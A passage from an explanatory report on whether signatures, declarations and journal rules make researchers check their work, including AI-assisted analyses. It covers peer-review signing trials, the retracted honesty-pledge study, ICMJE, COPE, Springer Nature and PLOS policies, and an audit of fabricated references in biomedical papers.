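Scientific journals have run randomised trials on whether peer reviewers do better work when they sign their reviews. Peer reviewers are outside experts who assess a paper before a journal decides whether to publish it. They traditionally stay anonymous, so an editor can ask some of them to reveal their names and compare the results. Psychologists have separately tested signed declarations, which are closer to what an author agrees to when she submits a paper.

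### Reviewers who gave their names

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial at the BMJ, a large general medical journal. In early 1998 the journal sent each of 125 consecutive papers to two reviewers. It asked one of them, chosen at random, to be named to the paper's authors and kept the other anonymous. Two editors who did not know which reviewers had agreed to be named scored every review from 1 to 5 on seven items, such as its discussion of the paper's methods and the evidence it gave for its comments. The researchers decided beforehand that a difference of 0.4 points would matter to an editor.

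Walsh and colleagues ran a similar trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry and published it in 2000. They asked 322 reviewers whether they would sign their reviews, and randomised only those of the 245 who agreed.

By late 1999, all of the BMJ's reviewers signed their reports to authors. In a trial, the journal told a randomly chosen group of reviewers that their signed reports might also appear on its website. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) describe the trial in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*.

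| | BMJ, names to authors | British Journal of Psychiatry | BMJ, reports online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Anonymous | Anonymous | Named to authors |
| More exposed group | Named to authors | Named to authors | Named to authors and perhaps online |
| Reviews | 226 | 358 | 471 |
| Quality, comparison group | 3.06 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| Quality, more exposed group | 3.09 | 3.35 | 3.40 |
| Minutes spent, comparison group | Similar in both groups | 99 | 157 |
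| Minutes spent, more exposed group | Similar in both groups | 123 | 182 |

Only the psychiatrists' reviews improved significantly, and their gain of 0.21 points was about half of what either journal had considered important.

The website trial is the easiest of the three to explain because everyone in it had already signed, so it tested whether more exposure helps people who are already exposed. The threat of having a report posted was also fairly weak. The BMJ posted reports only for papers it accepted, which were 50 of the 225 in the more exposed group, and it had put the full record online for 32 of those.

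The other two trials may not disagree. A gap as large as the one between 0.21 and 0.03 would arise by chance about one time in seven. If the difference is real, the reviewers' audience could plausibly explain it. Psychiatry is a smaller field than general medicine, so a reviewer is more likely to meet the authors at a conference. In an earlier BMJ trial, reviewers whose names went only to the paper's other reviewer wrote slightly better reviews. The other reviewer was a fellow expert whose opinion of the paper they didn't yet know, which is close to the kind of audience that, according to Tetlock, makes people criticise their own thinking.

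Refusals to review don't seem to explain why signing made so little difference in the BMJ's 1998 trial. In that trial, 35% of the reviewers asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous, so the named group lost some reluctant people whom the anonymous group kept. At the psychiatry journal, reviewers who had refused to sign continued to review anonymously, and their 57 reviews averaged only 2.78. If the BMJ's refusers were similar, losing them should have raised the named group's average, yet the two groups differed by only 0.03. Signing may have had even less effect than that difference suggests.

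For the website trial, the BMJ approached 1,039 reviewers and 55% declined. They declined before learning which group they would be in, so the two groups remained comparable. But everyone who took part had accepted that a signed report might go online. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that such people may already be unusually careful, which would leave little room for the threat of publication to improve their reviews. It's less clear that the prospect of publication put the others off. Among the first reviewers approached, the most common reason given for declining was being too busy, and the trial had no group for whom publication was ruled out.

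Publishing reports without requiring names seems to deter fewer people. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews at five Elsevier journals and found that publishing reports did not significantly reduce willingness to review, though the journals were not randomly assigned. According to *The present and future of peer review* (2025), most journals now let reviewers decide whether to sign. Ordinary signed reviews are therefore poor evidence of how signing affects reviews, because reviewers who know they have done a good job have less reason to hide their names.

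### Longer reviews and undetected errors

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the randomised trials. Revealing reviewers' identities probably has a small benefit. In the pooled trials, it improved the quality of reviews by 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

The score does not count errors, though, and Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot determine a review's accuracy. A reviewer can earn a high mark by discussing the statistics at length and backing up every comment, even if all of it is wrong.

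In another trial, BMJ editors did count errors. They inserted eight into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Reviewers who had to sign found an average of 1.7 errors when they weren't told who wrote the paper and 1.8 when they were. Anonymous reviewers found 2.1 and 1.9, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. About one reviewer in six found no errors, and nobody found more than five.

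This trial is the most relevant to automation bias because it measured whether people find more mistakes when their names are at stake, and they did not. But nearly half of the reviewers never replied, and reviewers have only the manuscript, whereas our blood-pressure researcher has the data. The reviewers may have been unable to find some of the errors however hard they tried.

Signing seems to make reviewers spend longer on a review. In both trials that found a difference, the more exposed reviewers took about 25 minutes more, though the pooled difference is not significant. Nobody recorded how they used the extra time. They may have looked up references or reread the statistical methods, or they may have reworded criticisms that the authors or the public would read under their names. The psychiatry journal's signed reviews were more courteous.

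Reviewers who signed were also less likely to recommend rejection. Psychiatrists who signed recommended rejecting 18% of papers, compared with 33% for those who did not. In the pooled trials, naming reviewers cut the odds of a recommendation to reject by almost half. This fits Tetlock's experiments on political opinions, because a reviewer who answers to a paper's authors knows what they want to hear. An editor who names reviewers in the hope of more scrutiny may therefore get more lenient recommendations, although the anonymous reviewers may have been too harsh.

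Adding a reviewer with the right skills looks more promising than asking reviewers to sign. Bruce and colleagues found that an additional statistical reviewer improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations. The estimate comes from only two trials with a total of 105 papers, and it measures how fully and clearly the papers reported the research, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.14 for signed reviews. Still, a statistician asked to review a paper's statistics has a definite task and the skills to do it, and signing a review doesn't give a reviewer either of these.

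### A signature at the top of the form

Most rules for authors ask for a declaration, and for several years psychologists seemed to have found an easy way to make declarations work. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and three colleagues reported that people cheat less if they sign a statement of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. They argued that signing first brings ethics to mind before people have a chance to cheat.

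In one experiment, people solved number puzzles for a dollar each and then reported their own scores on a mock tax form. Reportedly, 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty. Governments began moving the signature boxes on their forms to the top.

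Larger tests did not reproduce the effect. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants, and its co-authors include all five of the original authors. In the closest repetition of the puzzle experiment, 1,235 people signed at the top or the bottom of the form, and those who signed at the top cheated just as much.

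Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. With so many customers, random assignment should have made such a gap practically impossible. They suspected that the randomisation had failed, and they posted the data online.

Anonymous researchers downloaded the file. In 2021 they and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, showed that the problem was much worse. Customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, but not one had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of people had supposedly written their mileage by hand without rounding it. Half the rows were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, though the file alone could not show who. The journal retracted the paper that year.

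Two years later, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023) presented evidence that someone had also tampered with the puzzle experiment by moving rows by hand from one group to another. Harvard has since revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, the only author involved in collecting and analysing those data (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). She denies misconduct.

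The paper is itself a case of named responsibility, with five named authors. One of them checked the insurance file before publication and, according to Data Colada, noticed that the effect ran in the opposite direction to their hypothesis. She asked the co-author who had sent her the file, and he replied that he had accidentally switched the labels of the two groups, so she switched them back. She had found a real discrepancy, but she resolved it by asking the person who supplied the data, much as a researcher might ask an AI system whether it is sure. The people who uncovered the fabrication had no responsibility for the paper, but they had the raw data, which nobody outside the project could examine until 2020.

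### Pledges that name a particular act

The failed replications tested where people sign, so they don't show whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues say they lack the evidence to judge this. An extra signature prompt before a tax form did not help in Guatemala, but a similar prompt in the United States reportedly raised the median sales that vendors declared.

A much larger experiment has since tested the pledge itself. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they earned money and paid tax on the income they chose to report. Participants took one of 21 oaths or none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income people declared, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective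 nearly halved tax evasion.

The oath's wording mattered a great deal. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, an account from the business school of one of the researchers, says that the best oath named the exact behaviour required, which was reporting one's final income from the task honestly. The second best stated that misreporting income was forbidden. Appeals to morality or to responsibility towards others had surprisingly little effect. Two of the oaths, including the best one, worked better when people retyped them instead of ticking a box. Oaths also worked somewhat better immediately before the report than before the task, but that difference was not significant.

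So pledges can reduce lying, at least in an online game with small sums at stake and nobody watching. Automation bias isn't lying, however. The players knew what they had earned and were tempted to report less, whereas our blood-pressure researcher believes that night work raises blood pressure by 17 points and could honestly swear to it.

A general declaration leaves her in that position. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people scrutinise chatbots' answers, has a typical one. Its authors used AI tools to modify their analysis code and state that they checked all the analyses and "take responsibility for the reported results". A reader can't tell from this what they compared with what, though they may well have checked thoroughly. Our researcher could sincerely sign the same words after reading one paragraph, if she regards that as checking. The statement on the mock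 tax form began "I declare that I carefully examined this return", but the experimenters measured only cheating, so the results can't show whether anyone examined the form more carefully.

A more specific declaration might work differently. Suppose the journal asks her to confirm that she sorted every column of the original file and looked at its highest and lowest values. She can't know whether she is right without checking, but she does know whether she did this. If she didn't, she has to lie, leave the statement unsigned or sort the columns, which would reveal the 999s.

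This is a conjecture, and the tax game supports only part of it. The players only had to type in a number they already knew, while a researcher may have to spend hours on the work she is vouching for. A false claim to have done that work would also be very hard to expose. She should see the declaration's wording before she starts. If she first sees it on the submission page, she has already written a paper around the 17 points, and people who have committed to a conclusion tend to defend it.

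The peer-review trials suggest that general declarations would have a modest effect. An author is already named on her paper, so a declaration adds little exposure. The website trial also added exposure for people who were already exposed, and quality rose by a negligible 0.04 points. A declaration also gives readers less to assess than a signed review, since it contains only the author's claim that she checked her analysis and none of the reasoning that a review would show.

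Nobody seems to have published a trial in which researchers either sign or don't sign for an AI-assisted analysis that contains known errors. The closest is Liu and Wu's experiment with Chinese doctors, in which a statement of full responsibility made practically no difference to accuracy. That statement was general, and the doctors did not have to confirm that they had done any particular check.

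A specific declaration can also cover only the checks its author thought of. Sorting the columns would not have helped if the clinic had filled its gaps with a plausible 128, and it can't show whether to adjust for body weight. A journal could lengthen the list, but each added line makes it more tempting to tick them all at once.

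## Journal rules that make authors responsible for AI-assisted analyses

Medical journals already hold authors responsible for analyses run by an AI system. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors that has set standards for medical papers for decades. In January, the group added sections on AI and on authors' access to data (ICMJE, 2026). The question is whether either section would make our blood-pressure researcher open the file before she signs.

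### What every author agrees to

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them. She must:

1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the paper or critically review its intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated and resolved.

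Under the fourth criterion, authors promise to get questions answered, which is a narrower duty than making sure that everything is right. They have nothing to do until somebody asks a question. If no reader asks why night work raises blood pressure by 17 points, our researcher can keep her promise without ever sorting the column.

Authors should also be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part, and should have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. But an author can have confidence in a colleague without checking anything. Trusting an honest colleague is reasonable, but it doesn't catch an AI system's mistake that she passes on in good faith.

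The ICMJE leaves it to the authors, rather than the journal, to check who meets the criteria for authorship, and refers disputes to their institution. The corresponding author deals with the journal and should be available after publication to answer criticism and requests for data, but the ICMJE does not make this person more responsible for the analysis than the other authors.

An AI system that ran the analysis and drafted the results has arguably done the work described in the first two criteria, but the ICMJE excludes it from authorship because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. According to *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*,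 all 97 neurology journals whose guidelines mentioned AI barred it from authorship, and 96 required authors to disclose its use.

The ban on listing AI systems as authors ensures that readers can question every listed author, but not that any of them knows the answer. A human has to accept responsibility for the code even when an AI system wrote it.

### What authors must disclose and check

ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which opens the new Section V, makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything they produce with AI. This requirement goes further than the fourth authorship criterion because authors must review the output even if no one questions it.

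ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* and *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* give the detailed rules, which are different for an analysis that an AI system ran than for prose that it wrote.

| | AI-run analysis | AI-written prose |
|---|---|---|
| Where to disclose it | Cover letter and Methods section | Cover letter and acknowledgments |
| What to disclose | Tool, version and, where applicable, prompts, in enough detail for others to replicate the approach | Which tool, and for what purpose |
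| What to check | Review the output carefully | Review and edit the text, and check references in a database such as PubMed or against the originals |
| What to be able to affirm | Nothing specific to the analysis | That the paper contains no plagiarism and its references support its statements |

Authors of both kinds of paper also accept the general accountability in the fourth criterion.

The checks are much more definite for prose than for analyses. An author can verify a reference against independent evidence by looking it up in PubMed. For an analysis, the ICMJE asks her to "carefully review and edit" the output, as if it were a paragraph, without specifying whether she should read the code, rerun it or compare the cleaned file with the original. Our researcher could therefore honestly call reading one paragraph a careful review.

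Disclosure requirements are stricter for an analysis, but meeting them may not reveal what went wrong. Suppose her only prompt was "Clean the data and compare night workers with day workers." A reader of this prompt learns nothing about the 999s or the 300 deleted rows, because the system handled both without further instructions. A reader who gives the same prompt to the same version of the system may also get different code. If the new code treats the 999s as missing, the reader will find a different result but won't know why. The original code would explain the difference, but the ICMJE's list of tool, version and prompts does not mention code.

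Researchers who want to report more can use GAMER, a nine-item checklist for generative AI in medical studies. It covers AI use in the research as well as the writing. JournalMetrics explains that GAMER's developers were responding to reviews that found most studies left out details such as the model version.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) argues that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. In the blood-pressure study, such a record might include the line "deleted 300 rows as duplicates because patient numbers repeat". The doctors at either clinic would probably have spotted the mistake, since they know both clinics number their patients from 1.

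The ICMJE warns that failing to disclose AI use may require correction and can sometimes count as misconduct. Its section on authors has no similar warning for authors who disclose AI use but don't check the output. An author worried about consequences therefore has a clearer reason to disclose AI use than to look for the AI's errors.

### Access to the data

According to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with partners outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to participate in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis.

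The rule seems aimed mainly at companies that sponsor a study and keep the data to themselves. It also appears among the rules for clinical trials, and the blood-pressure study is not a trial because the researchers did not assign anyone to work nights. An editor could still apply the rule to this study, since the paragraph refers to study results in general.

Our researcher would easily satisfy this rule, because the file is on her computer and she uploaded it to the AI system herself. But the rule only requires that she be able to review the data, not that she actually do so. A question from an editor would be more useful, particularly one about who had looked at the data after the AI system cleaned them. An author who expected that question would have a good reason to look. But the ICMJE makes the question optional, so most authors can assume that no editor will ask it.

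The JAMA journals have a stricter rule that every report of original data must declare that at least one author had complete access to the study's data and takes responsibility for the accuracy of the analysis. *Is “Full Access to All the Data” Necessary?* (2026) argues that this statement is false in a rapidly growing number of articles, including up to 100 in the JAMA family. The studies used TriNetX, a platform where researchers define groups of patients on a dashboard and choose from a limited selection of analyses.

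Authors who signed the declaration may not have meant to deceive anyone, since an author who has seen everything on the dashboard could easily believe she has seen all the data. But the example is discouraging for anyone who hopes that specific declarations will work better than general ones. This declaration states a definite fact and requires somebody to take responsibility for it, yet if the essay is right, authors have signed it many times when it was untrue, and the journals did not notice.

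An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, can put an author in a similar position. If it fetches and cleans the records and returns only a table of results, she may never see any of the records. Unlike a TriNetX user, she could open the file, but she has to think of doing so.

### Where publishers differ

COPE's position is the least demanding. Authors must describe in the Methods section which AI tool they used to collect or analyse data and how, and they are fully responsible for everything in the paper, but COPE does not require them to check anything or to show that they have. However, COPE later issued guidelines telling journals to retract papers when accountability is uncertain or authors have concealed their use of AI, as Library Learning Space (2025) reports.

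Other publishers explicitly require verification. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* makes authors accountable for carefully verifying the accuracy, comprehensiveness and impartiality of all AI output. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, explain a similar rule at the Journal of Clinical Investigation and its sister journal, which now print an AI disclosure in every paper. Authors must verify AI output, but they only have to disclose which tools they used and for which tasks. In their own disclosure, for example, the editors state that one of them used Google searches, which provide AI overviews, on October 2, 2026, but they don't say whether she checked the overviews.

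*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk. Green uses support the work without influencing scientific judgement. Amber uses may influence interpretation and need human verification. Red uses, such as fabricating data, are not allowed.

The policy rates data cleaning and deduplication green, though these are the steps that went wrong in the blood-pressure study. It rates recommending a statistical model amber, so it requires more care over whether to adjust for body weight than over the column that ruined the result.

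Springer Nature describes green uses as likely to be reversible and verifiable, and this use is both. Our researcher can restore the deleted rows and find the 999s by sorting the data. But checking was just as easy in Skitka's flight simulator, and students often didn't do it. An easily checked error is low-risk only if someone checks for it, and a green label may make researchers less likely to check.

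The publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* is stricter about statistics. Researchers must validate the results of AI-assisted analyses and should compare the AI's suggestions with other tools or expert advice. These rules call for independent evidence, but "other tools" could include a second AI system that receives the already cleaned file and therefore finds nothing wrong. Authors must also describe the AI's role in the Methods section and add an AI Use Declaration confirming that they take full accountability. The declaration must also cover AI-assisted copy editing, which an older Springer Nature policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, had exempted.

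The rules are less clear about conclusions written by an AI system. The red list includes generating analyses or conclusions "and presenting them as human-derived", which suggests that an author may use them if she discloses their origin. But the press release *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* lists using AI to generate conclusions as an example of what is not permitted, without that qualification. An author whose AI agent produced everything from the cleaned data file to the final paragraph would have to ask the editor whether this is allowed.

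PLOS, a non-profit publisher, comes closest to asking authors for evidence that they checked AI outputs. According to Enago's spring 2026 summary, *PLOS AI Guidelines*, authors must name the tools, describe how they used them and explain how they validated the outputs. PLOS has revised its policy this year, and Routledge (2026) presents the changes on behalf of the journal's editors in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. In *Research integrity and publication ethics*, PLOS says the revision brings its rules together and clarifies what authors must disclose, so the duty to explain validation probably still applies.

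An author can't easily meet this duty with a stock sentence about taking responsibility. If our researcher has only read the AI system's paragraph, she must either write that she found it plausible, which looks weak in a Methods section, or check it properly. But she chooses the check, so she can rerun the AI system's code, get the same 17 points, and report a successful validation, even though rerunning the code could never have found the 999s.

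PLOS authors are also responsible for the accuracy of their methods descriptions, according to Manusights. This rule could catch more errors than one might expect. If the AI system writes that "missing readings were excluded", as its code was supposed to do, our researcher has to find out how the clinics recorded missing readings before she can vouch for that sentence, and she then discovers the 999s.

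Outsiders can also do some of the checking, because PLOS requires authors to make their data available. The people who exposed the fabricated insurance data in the honesty study needed little more than the raw file. But only PLOS Computational Biology requires authors to share their code, while the other PLOS journals encourage it. A reader of PLOS Medicine might therefore find the 999s in the data but be unable to see what the AI system did with them.

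### One guarantor or many accountable authors

Most of these rules apply to authors as a group and do not specify who checks the work. In 1997, Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of JAMA, and his colleagues Yank and Emanuel proposed replacing authors with contributors and guarantors. The paper would describe what each contributor did, and contributors would answer for their own part, while at least one guarantor would answer for the whole paper.

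In *Authorship is dying*, Smith (1997) announced that the BMJ, which he edited, would publish such lists for researchers who wanted them. He agreed that someone had to take overall responsibility, because in too many cases of fraud nobody had accepted it. Rennie wanted guarantors to "organise, oversee, and double check", but Smith doubted that one person could double-check a study that combined molecular biology, statistics and economics. He suggested that the guarantor might sometimes be the person who had hired the researchers, even if she had contributed little to the study, much as a government minister answers for a department.

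Smith's version is more realistic, but it loses the part of the job that finds errors. A minister can resign over a mistake she had no chance of noticing. Smith hoped guarantors would want to make sure that the contributors' departments had high standards of ethics and supervision. That might prevent some fraud, but it would not make anyone check the data, even by sorting a column.

Contributor statements have become more standardised since then. In 2018 a group led by Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, recommended that journals use CRediT, a fixed list of roles such as formal analysis, software and validation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center quotes the group's aim of showing "which author is responsible for which contributions". However, these statements usually describe what people did, and authors can leave a role empty. A paper can list someone under "software"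 and nobody under "validation" without breaking a rule, although an attentive reviewer would know to ask about validation.

The ICMJE comes close to making every author answer for everything, which can still leave a file unchecked. In a hypothetical paper with six authors, if each independently has a 10% chance of opening the original file, the chance that at least one does is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). If sharing the duty halves each author's chance, the total falls to 26%. One guarantor with a 60% chance of looking would do better than either group, but worse than six people with a 20% chance each, who together would have a 74% chance. The case for a guarantor therefore depends on people checking less when they share a duty, and on the guarantor taking hers seriously.

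In March 2026, Véronique Kiermer of PLOS and her co-authors, who include the editors of Nature and JAMA, published a proposal that combines the two approaches. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Scholars Focus on Credit, Accountability, and Transparency in Scientific Authorship Guidelines* (2026), they accept that authors cannot always realistically be accountable for every aspect of a large study. They propose that each author remain accountable for their own contribution, and that at least some ensure that questions about any part are investigated and resolved, and that the resolution is documented. The documentation requirement improves on the ICMJE's criteria because it leaves a record that others can inspect, but it still depends on someone asking a question.

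Kiermer and her colleagues also reviewed almost 150 leading US research universities. Nearly all had authorship guidelines, but only 42% explicitly linked authorship to accountability. A researcher may therefore not learn what authorship commits her to until she submits a paper to a journal.

Fenner describes another compromise, from an article in Nature, in which one author from each collaborating group would sign for that group's work. He thought this would help against honorary authorship but be hard to enforce in large projects. An AI agent adds another problem because it doesn't belong to any of the groups.

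### When the rules apply and who is watching

| Rule | What it demands for an AI-run analysis | When | Audience | Evidence of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, fourth criterion | Get questions about any part resolved | When someone asks | Whoever asks | None |
| ICMJE, Section V | Disclose the AI's use and review its output | Submission | Editors, reviewers, readers | None |
| ICMJE, data access | Be able to review the data | Before submission | An editor who asks | Names of authors with access |
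| COPE | Disclose the tool and how authors used it | Submission | Editors, reviewers, readers | None |
| Springer Nature | Disclose the AI's use and validate its results | Submission | Editors, reviewers, readers | Human judgement "must be demonstrable" for amber uses |
| PLOS | Disclose the AI's use and how authors validated its output | Submission | Editors, reviewers, readers | A description of the validation |
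| JAMA journals | One author has full access to the data and answers for the analysis | Submission | Editors, reviewers, readers | A statement |
| Rennie's guarantor | Double-check the whole project | Before and after publication | Anyone with a question | None |

The ICMJE's fourth criterion commits authors to correcting errors after somebody else has found them. COPE's disclosure rule may make an author feel answerable, but it does not require her to verify anything. Section V calls for verification but does not require any evidence of it. Springer Nature wants human judgement to be demonstrable but does not specify how, and only PLOS asks authors to describe how they checked. None of these rules requires a check likely to find a particular kind of error.

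Reviewers and readers are the kind of audience Tetlock's work favours, since an author can't be sure what they will object to. But nearly all of the journal rules have a timing problem, because authors usually see the declaration only after writing the paper. They could read the rules earlier. The ICMJE already advises researchers to settle authorship while they plan the work, and they could decide then who will check the AI system's output, and how.

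### Six authors and an AI agent

Suppose the blood-pressure paper has six authors. Our researcher leads the study. Two doctors, one from each clinic, supply the records. A statistician recommends the regression model, a doctoral student instructs the AI agent, and a professor helps design the study and revises the draft. The agent writes 900 lines of code, runs them and returns a table.

Under the ICMJE's criteria, all six authors agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. If an editor asks who is responsible for the analysis, the other five will name the student. She chose the agent, wrote the prompts and passed on the table, so she would probably agree. But she may never have read the code, and the others may have assumed she had. The Methods section gives the agent's name, its version and the prompts, and everyone has access to the data. The paper can therefore meet all the ICMJE's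 disclosure requirements even if nobody has checked the code.

Springer Nature's policy requires the authors to show human judgement in the choice of model, which the statistician can do by explaining why he recommended it. The data cleaning is marked green, so they are less likely to prepare a similar explanation for it. Under the PLOS rules, somebody has to write down how the authors validated the output. The six are likely to discover only then that each had left the checking to someone else.

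A guarantor might discover it sooner. If our researcher takes on the role as Rennie defined it, she has to check the agent's work or make sure that someone else does. She may not be able to read 900 lines of code, but she can compare the cleaned file with the original and see that the cleaned one has 300 fewer rows and a highest blood pressure of 999. If the professor becomes guarantor in Smith's sense, he can promise to answer for the paper without comparing the files.

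Even a careful reading of the code might miss errors, because the knowledge needed to find them is spread across the group. The student can see that the code keeps every number in the blood-pressure column, but she may not know which values the clinics used for missing readings. The doctor whose clinic typed 999 knows that, but has no reason to open the code. Telling them both that they are accountable for everything does not give either one the other's knowledge.

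The authors could solve this by dividing the checking according to what each knows. The student would go through the code and list, in plain words, every rule it applies to the data, such as which values it treats as missing and which rows it deletes. Each doctor would check the list against his own clinic's records. The statistician would rerun the corrected code from the original files, and our researcher, as guarantor, would sign only when she had their notes. The contributor statement could then name who did each check, as well as who designed the study and wrote the paper.

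None of the journals requires this, and the authors would have to do it before writing the results. The student's list might take her a day. The doctor would need about a minute to see that 999 was missing from it.

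## Fabricated references, penalties and submission limits

An author can check a reference far more easily than an analysis. Looking it up takes about a minute and requires no statistics or knowledge of how the data were recorded. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, and authors are already responsible for the ones they print. If signing a paper makes authors check anything an AI system gave them, it should make them check their references.

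### An audit of 2.5 million papers

In May 2026, The Lancet published a letter in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues counted references to papers that don't exist. They examined 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of the archive PubMed Central. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, an article from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method. Software looked up each reference's identifier, a code that should lead to one publication, and compared that record with the details in the citing paper. If the two differed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases, including Google Scholar. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. If the publication existed but the identifier belonged to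 something else, the reference counted as an ordinary error.

Among 97.1 million references, the researchers found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 4 | 51.3 (end of year) | 56.9 |

The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose twelvefold between 2023 and the end of 2025, which is the figure news reports usually mention. By early 2026 the rise was about fourteenfold. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose less, about tenfold, because the average number in each affected paper also rose, from 1.1 in 2023 to roughly 1.6 in early 2026.

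Most of the affected papers had one or two fake references, but 246 had three or more. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Each fake suited the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Review articles, which summarise other people's research, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

The audit's mistakes probably make the rise look too small. About 9% of the references the researchers labelled fabricated, or some 360, may be real. If these false alarms are spread evenly over the 2.5 million papers, they account for more than a third of the 2023 rate but less than 3% of the 2026 rate. The researchers must also have missed some fakes, since they could verify only 97.1 million of the 126 million references they collected. They checked only whether a publication exists, so a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it would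 have passed.

### Did responsible authors check?

The timing suggests that chatbots caused much of the increase. The rise was sharpest in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely used chatbots would have reached the archive. But Topaz and his colleagues also mention changes in which journals the archive covers, and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers. Eleven papers published in a single surgical journal in 2025 had the same two core co-authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Someone who buys a place on a paper presumably doesn't expect to answer questions about it, so papers like these are weak evidence of how honest researchers respond to responsibility.

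The audit also cannot show that responsibility rules have failed, because the number of fabricated references might have risen even faster without them. Publishers and editors' groups told authors that they were responsible for AI output at about the time authors started using chatbots. Nearly every journal adopted such a rule, so there is no obvious comparison group.

It is also unclear how many fabricated references authors caught, because the audit counts only those that got through. The researchers cite earlier studies in which 30% to 69% of the biomedical references produced by language models were fabricated. Suppose one draft in ten had contained a single reference from a chatbot that fabricates 30% of its references. If nobody had checked, one paper in 33 would contain a fake. The actual figure of one in 277 would then mean that authors had caught almost nine out of ten fakes. But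 if only one draft in eighty had contained such a reference, the same figure would mean that practically nobody had checked.

Thousands of papers got past their authors, reviewers and editors with a fabricated reference that any of them could have looked up, so a signature doesn't guarantee even a one-minute check. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that most people assume someone is checking. This is diffusion of responsibility across a whole publishing system rather than between two students in a flight simulator.

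A researcher who is careless with references isn't necessarily careless with the analysis, though. Our blood-pressure researcher could have spent a week on the data and then let a chatbot fill in the references because she thinks of them as a formality. She could also look up every reference and still publish the 999s. Someone could test whether the two kinds of carelessness go together by rerunning the analyses of papers with fabricated references and of similar papers without them, then comparing the error rates.

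Publishers rarely took the final step, correcting the error. At the time of the audit, they had acted on about 45 of the affected papers and taken no action on the other 98.4%, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. They may not have known about most of the remaining papers, but some of the invented studies have since appeared in systematic reviews that doctors use to decide on treatments.

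In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, wrote that authors must be accountable for everything in a paper, including the references. Authors at most medical journals have already agreed to that under the ICMJE's criteria. Topaz and his colleagues recommend that publishers check the references of every submission automatically. This seems more likely to work than accountability, because software can search for thirty titles whether or not anyone feels responsible for them, although authors who know about the software may stop checking references themselves. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was exploring such a system (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

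### Rejections, bans and suspensions

Some journals and the preprint server arXiv have added penalties to the requirement that authors sign for their work. Preprints are papers that authors post online before peer review, and arXiv is the main server for them in physics, mathematics and computer science.

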